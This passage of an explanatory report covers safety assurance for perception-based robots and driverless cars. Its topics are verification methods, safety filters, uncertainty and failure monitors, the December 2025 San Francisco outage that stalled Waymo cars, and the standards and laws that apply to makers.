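where p is the estimated distance from the centreline in metres, θ the estimated heading error in degrees and φ the steering angle. It stops turning when the right-hand side is zero. If the network constantly reads the heading 1 degree too high, the plane therefore settles 0.6 metres to one side. A constant error of 2.6 degrees would be enough to break Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement.

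Later methods produce tighter proofs and can handle more complicated images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) narrows the region that the taxiing plane might end up in; the earlier method's region was 175% larger. It also studies a car's emergency braking, where the earlier method could not prove any state safe. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settles every state in the greyscale version of that braking problem, either by proving it safe or by finding a crash from it. The best previous method had left 38% of those states undecided. In the colour version, which nobody had verified before, the paper settles over 80% of states.

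Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the generator's arbitrary input numbers with physical quantities such as lighting. An engineer can then see which conditions the proof covers and compare its range of lighting with the lighting on the actual road. The proof still doesn't cover conditions that were left out of the generator's inputs.

### Filters for VLA policies

A VLA policy may contain no explicit distance from which to calculate h. SafeVLA instead trains the policy to complete tasks while keeping a separate penalty for unsafe behaviour below a limit. No extra software has to run on the robot, but the limit applies to average behaviour in training, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular movement is safe.

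VLSA adds a safety layer that can alter the movements a policy commands, without changing the policy itself. An engineer can inspect such a layer and use it with different policies, but the layer needs its own estimate of where the obstacles are. If that estimate puts a glass 5 centimetres from its true position, the layer has the same problem as the robot near the wall.

The safety filter also has to act on the final movement commands, because Xie and colleagues' tests suggested that correcting the plan may barely change what the arm does. If the policy produces 50 movements from one image, the filter needs fresh sensor readings while the robot carries out those movements.

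Latent-space filters address hazards that are hard to express as a distance, such as spilling a drink. They use a model that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change with each action. From examples of failure, the filter learns which states are bad and which earlier states make failure unavoidable, and it intervenes before the robot reaches them. Any guarantee applies to the learned model rather than to the physical world. If the model represents an unfamiliar cup of tea as an empty cup, the filter won't intervene to prevent a spill.

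A fair test of these methods has to report both collisions and completed tasks, because a filter that froze the arm would prevent all collisions but complete no tasks. A filter can raise the success rate by preventing collisions that would have ruined the task, but it can also lower the rate by pushing the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training. This could be a serious problem for policies such as π0, which rarely succeeded from changed starting poses. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of current robots, finds that demonstrations so far offer no general guarantee of calibrated perception or of safety over long tasks.

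### Hazards missing from the calculation

The main objection to all these guarantees is that a filter protects only against hazards that someone has modeled and the sensors have detected. In the wall example, h contains the distance to one wall. If a person stands between the robot and the wall, and the software has no term for people, the filter will let the robot drive into them while h is still well above zero.

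The crashes described earlier show how both conditions can fail. A filter that kept a minimum distance from every tracked object would not have stopped the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian, because the software was no longer tracking her. A filter that accounted only for solid obstacles would not have kept the car in San Antonio out of the floodwater, even though the car had detected it. A larger error margin would not have helped in either case.

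Designers can reduce the problem by having the robot enter only space it has confirmed to be free and treat everything it hasn't seen as occupied, instead of just avoiding known obstacles. The planner used by Dixit and colleagues works this way, and it also rejects any movement after which a collision would be unavoidable. A robot with this rule would slow down before a blind corner without knowing whether anyone was around the corner.

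This helps with hidden hazards, but the robot still has to judge correctly which space is free. A laser scanner's beam can pass through a glass door, making the doorway appear open. Even empty space may be unsafe to enter, like the smoke-filled lane in Las Vegas.

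## Can a machine recognise its own uncertainty and stop or ask for help?

A safety filter can't protect against a hazard that its designers left out, so a machine also needs a way to recognise situations it can't handle. Suppose a robot has to put a bowl in a microwave. The kitchen may look unlike anything in its training data. It may look familiar but contain two bowls, so that the robot can't tell which one its owner means. Or the robot may have picked up the right bowl but be losing its grip. A detector for one of these problems can easily miss the other two, so researchers have developed different methods for them.

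### Unfamiliar scenes

A neural network turns each camera image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar scenes usually get similar lists. Software can therefore measure how much a new scene differs from familiar ones. FIPER, a monitor described by Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) in *RESCUE*, combines a score for how unfamiliar the scene is with a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its next chunk of movements. It sets the alarm thresholds for both by applying conformal prediction to successful runs.

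An engineer can set an alarm threshold using the most unfamiliar moment in each of a set of successful runs, so that a new successful run under the same conditions has at most, say, a 5% chance of setting off the alarm. This requires no examples of failure, which helps because a robot can fail in so many ways. But it doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of failures.

An alarm triggered by unfamiliar scenes will often go off when there is no danger, and it can miss hazards in scenes that look familiar. A new tablecloth may greatly change the embedding, the model's numerical representation of the image, without affecting the robot's grasp. A wet glass is more slippery than a dry one but looks almost the same. The alarm also doesn't show whether the cause is a new room or a dirty camera lens.

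### Asking when more than one option remains

KnowNo, introduced by Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addresses the two-bowl problem. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the software records the probability it gives to each one. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against longer sentences, which tend to get lower probabilities just because they have more words.

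The model may be overconfident, so the robot can't assume these probabilities are accurate. Suppose an engineer collects 99 scenarios with known right answers and wants the robot to keep the right option 85% of the time. The engineer finds the 85th highest of the probabilities that the model gave to the right answers. If that is 0.20, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. It acts if one option remains and asks a person if more than one does. The invented numbers below show how two instructions might turn out.

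| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in microwave | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Metal bowl in microwave | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Plastic bowl in sink | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Metal bowl in sink | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Not listed | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The robot asks which bowl to use after the first instruction and goes ahead after the second. If the owner wanted 95% instead of 85%, the threshold might fall to 0.03, and the robot would ask even when the owner specified the plastic bowl.

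If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses a wrong step only when the right option has fallen below the threshold. The guarantee therefore holds even if the model rates the options poorly, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. GPT-3.5, for example, tended to favour the letters D and E whatever options they stood for. With KnowNo it still reached the 85% target, but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L.

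Ren and colleagues tested the method with PaLM-2L on two real robots. One worked in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, and the other sorted toy food according to a simulated owner's preferences, with a target of 75%. The "simple threshold" in the table adds options, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities reach a set total.

| Robot | Method | Right plans | Finished tasks | Trials with a question |
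|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple threshold | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food sorting | Simple threshold | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

Although a robot that asks for help in 92% of trials isn't very independent, no robot could have done well in these trials without asking, because the researchers deliberately made many instructions ambiguous and hid some of the owner's preferences.

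Sorting food takes several decisions, and each action changes what the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues extended the method to such tasks by treating the whole task as one data point and scoring it by the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step. Another extension covers cases with several acceptable answers, such as when the robot could bring either of two drinks.

Neither extension covers errors in perception or movement, which the researchers left to future work. The guarantee assumes that the model has a correct description of the scene. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the model won't detect any ambiguity and the robot won't ask for help. The guarantee also doesn't cover the 11-point gap between the kitchen robot's rate of correct plans and its rate of finished tasks, because the robot chose the right step and then failed to carry it out.

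### Noticing that a task is failing

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy outputs movements, so it has no list of options to count. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the policy's internal numbers instead. At every step, their detector, VLA-TuG, takes the embeddings of two camera views and the instruction. A small network with a memory of earlier steps turns them into a failure score in less than a millisecond, and an alarm goes off when the score crosses a threshold.

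People marked the moment when each failed run began to go wrong and somebody would have needed to step in. Podolinsky and colleagues trained the detector on what came before that moment. They reasoned that a detector trained on the aftermath would learn to recognise a bowl on the floor rather than one about to fall. On unfamiliar tasks, this raised a combined measure of early detection by up to 30% over the best of the earlier detectors they trained for comparison.

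Most earlier detectors set a limit on false alarms but not on missed failures. VLA-TuG looks for an alarm threshold that keeps both within set limits. Whenever it found one, both limits held in tests on familiar tasks, compared with 57% to 71% of the time for other detectors. On unfamiliar tasks, where a robot most needs the alarm, the false-alarm limit held only 40% to 86% of the time, depending on the test, compared with 0% to 21% for the other detectors.

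VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. This could help the robot choose a response, since loosening the grip may help with a stuck drawer but not with a slipping glass.

Combining different signs of trouble can help too. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses one signal that detects failures early and another that detects them more accurately. The early signal does particularly well when a robot keeps repeating the same failed movement. Neither signal was reliable on every task by itself.

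Published warning times can make a detector look better than it is unless they are read alongside the share of failures it missed. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) averages detection time only over the failed runs in which the alarm went off. A detector that caught one failure out of ten after two seconds would therefore have a shorter average detection time than one that caught all ten after three seconds.

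### Why most alarms for rare failures are false

*MOON* (2026) gives unusually complete counts for an alarm on a simulated agent that follows written directions through buildings.

| | Runs that would fail | Runs that would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 375 | 152 |
| No alarm | 291 | 1,021 |
| Total | 666 | 1,173 |

The alarm missed 43.7% of failures, and when it did go off, it was typically 13 small steps after the agent had left the route. It also went off in 13.0% of the runs that would have succeeded. The researchers had aimed for 10%, and the rate may have been higher because they set the threshold in familiar buildings. Still, 71% of the alarms were correct.

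This share depends heavily on how often the agent fails. If p is the failure rate, d the share of failures that the alarm detects and f the share of good runs in which it goes off by mistake, then

share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

In these tests, 36% of runs failed. Suppose a better agent failed in only 1% of runs, and the alarm's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. In 10,000 runs there would be 100 failures, and the alarm would catch 56 of them. It would also go off in 1,283 of the 9,900 successful runs, so only 4% of alarms would correspond to actual failures.

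Even a better detector would raise many false alarms when failures are rare. If it caught every failure and went off in only 1% of successful runs, about half of its alarms would be false at a failure rate of 1%, and about 99% would be false at a failure rate of one in 10,000.

Acting on false alarms can do more harm than the failures themselves. After an alarm, the method in *MOON* clears the agent's memory and hands control to a recovery policy. Among runs with an alarm, this rescued 43.7% of the failing ones but spoiled 44.7% of the good ones. In the actual test, it rescued about 164 runs and spoiled about 68. With the better agent, the same recovery would rescue about 25 runs and spoil about 573.

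### What to do after a warning

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured whether acting on an alarm helps a robot arm. They saved the state of a simulated robot throughout each run, then returned to the saved moments and tried different responses, 128,340 times in all. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 tasks on LIBERO-Plus. Only 14 of those runs had a moment from which carrying on would probably have worked. When the robot could also pause, let go of the object, pull back and try again, the number rose to 34. But in other tests, the same retreat made success less likely.

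They also considered stopping the run and starting again. The highest false-alarm rate at which this saves time is, in simplified form,

f\* = p/(1 − p) × (time saved per failure) / (time lost per false alarm)

Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at once could raise false alarms in at most 2.0% to 3.3% of good runs before it made the average task slower than having no monitor. One real monitor, which counted the steps since the arm last made progress, had a target false-alarm rate of 5% and did make the average task slower. The limit would be lower for a policy that failed less often.

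That calculation counts only time, because the robot ran out of time in every failure in these tests. A spilled pan of hot oil is far worse than a restart. If only 4% of alarms are real, stopping is still worthwhile when a failure is more than about 23 times as bad as a needless stop, as long as stopping prevents the failure.

A machine can tolerate more false alarms if its first response disrupts its work little. If the car in the earlier examples slows from 40 to 30 miles per hour for 100 metres, it loses about two seconds, and its stopping distance falls from 32 metres to 20. A machine can also look again with little disruption when a new angle might resolve the uncertainty, for example if an arm can move its wrist camera to look behind a box.

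Stopping is safe for a robot arm above an empty table, but not for an arm holding a pan over a flame or for a car on a railway crossing. Asking a person for help takes time, so it helps only if the machine can wait safely where it is.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and request remote assistance when they are unsure what to do. That evening, many Waymo cars stopped in the road and requested assistance at the same time.

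Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of a large power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. They sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

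Such a system can be overwhelmed when many cars ask for help at once. Suppose 70 people each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 140. If 3,000 cars each ask once an hour, they send 50 requests a minute, and the staff can easily keep up. But if 800 of those cars enter a blackout and each asks every two minutes, they alone send 400 a minute, nearly three times what the staff can answer. The waiting cars then block others, as robotaxis blocked one another that night. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they handle each car separately.

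The county transportation authority's summary of a March 2026 city hearing, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (SFCTA), reports that over 1,500 Waymos stalled during the December power outage. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo's data and reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Wang's version seems more likely, since one car can stall several times and Waymo had only about 3,000 cars nationwide.

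At least 63 cars needed someone to come and move them. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the outage. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services.

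Koopman called it an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. It was also at least partly a design problem, because thousands of requests resulted from a power outage that Waymo could have alerted every car to. The company's main remedy is a set of updates that now give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and introduced a system for ranking urgent problems.

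The update makes sense for dark signals, since Waymo says its cars crossed those 7,000 without incident, but it may not help with the next event that confuses a whole fleet. After an earthquake, cars might ask for help with rubble or damaged bridges, and the answer would differ from street to street. KQED reports that a city supervisor has asked for an explanation of another traffic breakdown involving the fleet, on 4 July 2026. City departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices automatically, but the company did not commit to that at the hearing.

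### The people who answer

Waymo's remote staff have tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when remote staff might help Aurora's driverless trucks. Most companies let staff advise a car but not drive it, though Tesla also lets them drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

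The person who answers a car's request for help may have little time to understand the scene. Zoox's staff monitor its fleet and, during a request, can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see what it plans to do. Waymo's staff take the next request from a shared pool and do not watch cars continuously. The average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter to the US Senate. Waymo judges its staff on accuracy and speed. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one person for every 43 cars, though most cars need no help at any given moment.

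Waymo wrote that letter in reply to an inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey, who questioned seven companies. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says that all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. It also criticises Waymo for employing about half of its remote staff in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Messages between the staff there and the cars take about 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for staff in the United States.

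The extra tenth of a second would matter if these people were steering, but it matters much less when they are answering a query from a stationary car. Distance doesn't explain the best-known error either, because the agent who wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals was also in the United States, in Michigan.

The companies assured the senator that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its own sensors detect a cyclist there. But when it asks for help because it can't determine whether a bus's signals are on, it has little way to check the answer. KnowNo's guarantee has the same weakness, since it assumes that the person is right.

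The companies say a vehicle can pull over by itself if nobody answers its request for help or the connection fails. Aurora wrote that a missing answer should not affect "the safety of the truck". But a stopped vehicle can delay an ambulance behind it even if the vehicle itself is safe. In July, NHTSA called for an end to such interference after cases that included blocked ambulances and firefighters.

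Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most questions before anyone answers and ask less often per mile than they used to. But without that number, outsiders can't estimate how many requests the next emergency would cause, or how many wrong answers the cars receive on an ordinary day. If 3,000 cars each received ten answers a day and one in 1,000 was wrong, the fleet would receive 30 wrong answers a day, most perhaps about minor matters such as a dirty seat, but a few possibly about a school bus.

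## What do standards and laws require of makers?

No U.S. federal rule requires companies to publish the number of help requests, so they can keep it private. The oldest safety rules for vehicle electronics address a different problem, the risk that a part will break.

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers faults such as a broken sensor cable or a corrupted memory chip. Engineers list the hazards that a fault could cause, rate each one by its severity, its likelihood and how easily a driver could control it, and add backups and self-checks to match. This process would not have caught the main problem with Uber's car in Tempe, where the software discarded the pedestrian's movement history because its developers had written it to do so.

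Hoss and colleagues explain that the standard also assumes engineers can specify everything a component should do. Engineers can do this for a brake valve, but for a network that recognises pedestrians, the closest thing to a specification is the set of training images. No test can therefore fully confirm that the network does what it should.

### A delivery robot and a glass door

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns the dangers that remain when nothing has broken. A preliminary version dealt with driver assistance, but the 2022 edition extends to fully automated driving. The standard applies only to road vehicles, though its terms also suit other machines.

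Imagine a robot that carries parcels through an office building and drives into a closed glass door. Under the standard, the cause to look for is a functional insufficiency, which can take two forms. The specification is insufficient if the designers required the robot to stop for whatever its laser scanner detects but never considered glass. The performance is insufficient if they required it to stop for glass doors, but the laser beam passes through the glass and the scanner reports open space.

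Either weakness can cause harm only under a triggering condition, such as a clean, closed glass door that the robot approaches at an angle. A corridor with wooden doors would not trigger either one. Engineers therefore look for conditions that could expose a weakness, then change the design, restrict where the robot may go, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The standard sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the makers know about them. If nobody has thought of glass, the door is an unknown unsafe situation until the robot first bumps into it in a test and makes it a known one. Suppose the team then adds an ultrasonic sensor that detects glass 2 metres ahead. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs about 1 metre to stop, so a head-on approach is now safe. But a slanted approach may still be unsafe, because smooth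 glass can reflect the sound away from the robot.

Nobody can count the unknown situations, but a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how often new ones will turn up. If a team logs n deliveries, and n₁ kinds of trouble have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next delivery brings a new kind is about

n₁/n

With 12 such kinds in 10,000 deliveries, the chance is 0.12%, so a fleet making 1,000 deliveries a day should expect about one new kind of trouble every day. The estimate assumes that future deliveries resemble past ones, and it omits any trouble the robot failed to log. ISO 21448 largely lets the maker choose the method and decide how much risk to accept.

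### Arguing that a machine is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, sets out what such a case should cover. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, was its main original author.

According to Hoss and colleagues, who reviewed an early version, UL 4600 lists claims that the maker must support but does not prescribe particular perception tests. For the claim that perception works acceptably, the evidence must include at least the rates of missed objects and phantoms. Those rates don't measure how dangerous the errors are, as the example of the two missed cars showed, but the maker may add other metrics.

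The claim for the delivery robot might be that it will not hit a closed glass door. The argument is that either the building map shows the door or the ultrasonic sensor detects it. In a survey, 1% of glass doors were missing from the map. The sensor detected the glass in all 300 tests, so by the rule of three it probably misses no more than 1%. If the two errors are independent, the robot will miss at most about one door in 10,000.

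But the doors missing from the map may be mostly new, frameless ones, which are also the hardest for the sensor to detect. If it misses 20% of those, the robot will overlook one door in 500, even though the survey and the tests were both accurate. A good reviewer checks whether separate sources of error are linked in this way. The maker writes the safety case and has an interest in its conclusion, so the value of the case depends heavily on how independent and capable the reviewer is.

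ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on machine learning in road vehicles. It calls for separate safety requirements and checks for training data. Under similar guidance, the robot's developers would have to show that their images include enough glass doors, in different light and from different angles, that the labels are right, and that the test images are separate from the training images. They would also have to watch for changes after deployment, such as a new type of door.

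Makers have to repeat much of this work when they retrain a system. A retrained system counts as a new version and needs fresh validation, according to a UN paper on AI in vehicles summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Otherwise, a network retrained to detect glass doors could get worse at detecting people without anyone noticing.

### The United States: mostly after the fact

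These standards do not bind anyone unless a law or contract refers to them. In the United States, vehicle makers certify for themselves that their products meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards includes a test of how well an automated driving system (ADS) perceives the road. A company can therefore put an ADS into service without giving NHTSA any evidence about its perception errors. If the agency later finds a safety defect, it can seek a recall.

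States decide who may test or operate driverless vehicles, and their permit requirements vary. Because California issues these permits, it was able to bar Waymo from its freeways. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) asked Arizona to require applicants to submit a plan for managing crash risks and operator inattention, and to have experts review the plan before granting a permit. It also asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from developers and to evaluate those assessments.

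NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the order for dropping some driver-assistance crashes in which the car needed towing. For example, a maker may no longer have to report a crash in which a car using driver assistance misjudges a bend in fog and ends up in a ditch, provided that no air bag opened, nobody went to hospital and the car hit no pedestrian or cyclist. The order also does not cover a driverless car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, because there was no crash.

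NHTSA plans to add tests of driving ability. The federal rulemaking agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wants to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

That schedule looks optimistic. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered the agency to write 22 rules, and that by 2022 it had completed six, all late. The agency's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, which could also slow its defect investigations.

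### Approval in Europe, and the UN and Chinese rules

In the European Union, an authority must approve the driving system before a company can sell the vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers dangers that arise without a fault, such as those from "false/missed detection", fog, shadows and sunlight. The system must respond to roadworks, police officers and emergency vehicles, and recognise when fog or poor light has taken it outside its approved conditions.

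The maker has to show that the vehicle will not increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Comparing each scenario could reveal a defect that a fleet's average crash rate hides. A company could not offset a weakness at roadworks with good results elsewhere, but to make the comparison it would need to know how often human drivers make the same mistake there.

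The authority spot-checks the maker's argument and has the vehicle tested on a track and in traffic. Simulation can add to the required physical tests but can't replace them. The vehicle must also record each request to remote staff and each reply, which would help investigators reconstruct an error like the one in Austin.

Other provisions are weaker, such as the rule that a vehicle may not resume normal driving after a crash until a person or the system's own self-checks have confirmed that it is in a safe state. The Cruise car might have passed its own check, because it had misclassified its crash and had not detected that a person was underneath.

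Approvals under this scheme have come with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift the limit, starting with automated valet parking. It adds tests in which the car must stop for the "smallest relevant object", for instance when the object is just past the top of a ramp. But it defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and lets the maker specify it. A strict authority would need to check whether a crawling child is smaller than the object the maker has specified.

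The UN rules for self-driving cars were adopted in June 2026, but one version was not yet in force in early December. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported two votes on identical requirements, one under each of two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, countries recognise each other's approvals. The notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls that treaty's version "Draft United Nations Regulation No. [185]". It becomes binding on the countries that apply it unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. With 62 members, 13 objections would block it, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote.

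The United States, China and Canada backed the other version, which falls under a 1998 treaty without mutual recognition. That version has no direct effect on makers until a country writes it into its own law. Both versions rely more on safety cases, on-road monitoring and audits of the maker's safety management than on fixed pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

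China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 will replace a voluntary one on 1 July 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the new standard requires simulation, field and road tests. It covers Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may need a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need nobody to take over within the conditions they are designed for. Makers must give regulators documents on how the system works and what risks they have identified, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*.

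### Robots and the Machinery Regulation

The imagined delivery robot would come under a different European law, the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. Makers must assess a machine's risks and design it to reduce them. For most machines, makers can then declare compliance themselves.

An outside body must assess systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A maker would probably need that assessment if a learned camera system were the robot's only protection against hitting people, but probably not if a conventional safety scanner provided that protection and the camera only helped to plan the route. The wording leaves unclear whether a network that learned before sale and no longer changes counts as self-evolving. A self-evolving control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and space,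 and its data on safety decisions must remain available for a year.

The table compares what each set of rules asks for on perception errors.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence about perception errors |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | In force | None before sale; crash reports and recall filings afterwards |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | In force, mostly for small series | Analysis of missed and false detections, comparison with human driving by scenario, physical tests |
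| UN Regulation 185 | Draft, open to objections until 30 January 2027 | Safety case, simulation, track and road tests, monitoring |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Applies from 1 July 2027 | Risk documents, simulation, field and road tests |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment, with outside review of some learned safety functions |

### Approve first or correct later?

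Supporters of requiring approval before deployment can cite the school-bus recall, after which the violations continued. Even a successful recall protects only people who encounter the car afterwards.

An approval test might not have helped, though, because Waymo introduced the fault through an update to cars that were already carrying passengers. Authorities could review every update, but that would also slow repairs. A month-long review of the fix would have kept the faulty software on the road until mid-December instead of mid-November.

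Fixed tests and safety cases also differ in what counts as good evidence. Morrison wants standards that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. Fixed tests treat companies equally and are easy to enforce, but developers can tune a system to the tests, much as some robot policies did well on the LIBERO benchmark but not after the objects were moved. A safety case can cover hazards that the test leaves out, but two reviewers may judge it differently.

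Another argument for early deployment is that delaying a safer vehicle leads to deaths it would have prevented. Suppose driverless cars could do 5% of American driving with half the usual death rate. With roughly 40,000 road deaths a year, a one-year delay would lead to about 1,000 more deaths. If the cars' death rate were instead 50% higher than usual, the same delay would prevent about 1,000 deaths. The argument therefore depends on evidence about the particular vehicle. Waymo's injury figures support it for Waymo, but not for a new company with no record.

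The number of lives immediately at stake is also much smaller than 1,000. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover a distance over which average human drivers have about three fatal accidents. Even a perfect fleet would therefore prevent only about three a year. Slowing the growth of a safer service would do more harm.

Capping a staged deployment at 1,500 cars would limit the harm from an undiscovered defect, but a year's driving would provide almost no information about the death rate. At 50,000 miles per car, the fleet would cover 75 million miles a year, in which average American drivers would cause about one death. Authorities would therefore have to judge by injuries, near misses and performance at specific hazards before raising the cap.

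Delaying a safety requirement can also lead to deaths. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet a rule on automatic emergency braking. Morrison said the technology had progressed less than expected and needed thorough testing. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) found the delay confounding because the same department was speeding up the deployment of driverless cars that also rely on automatic braking.
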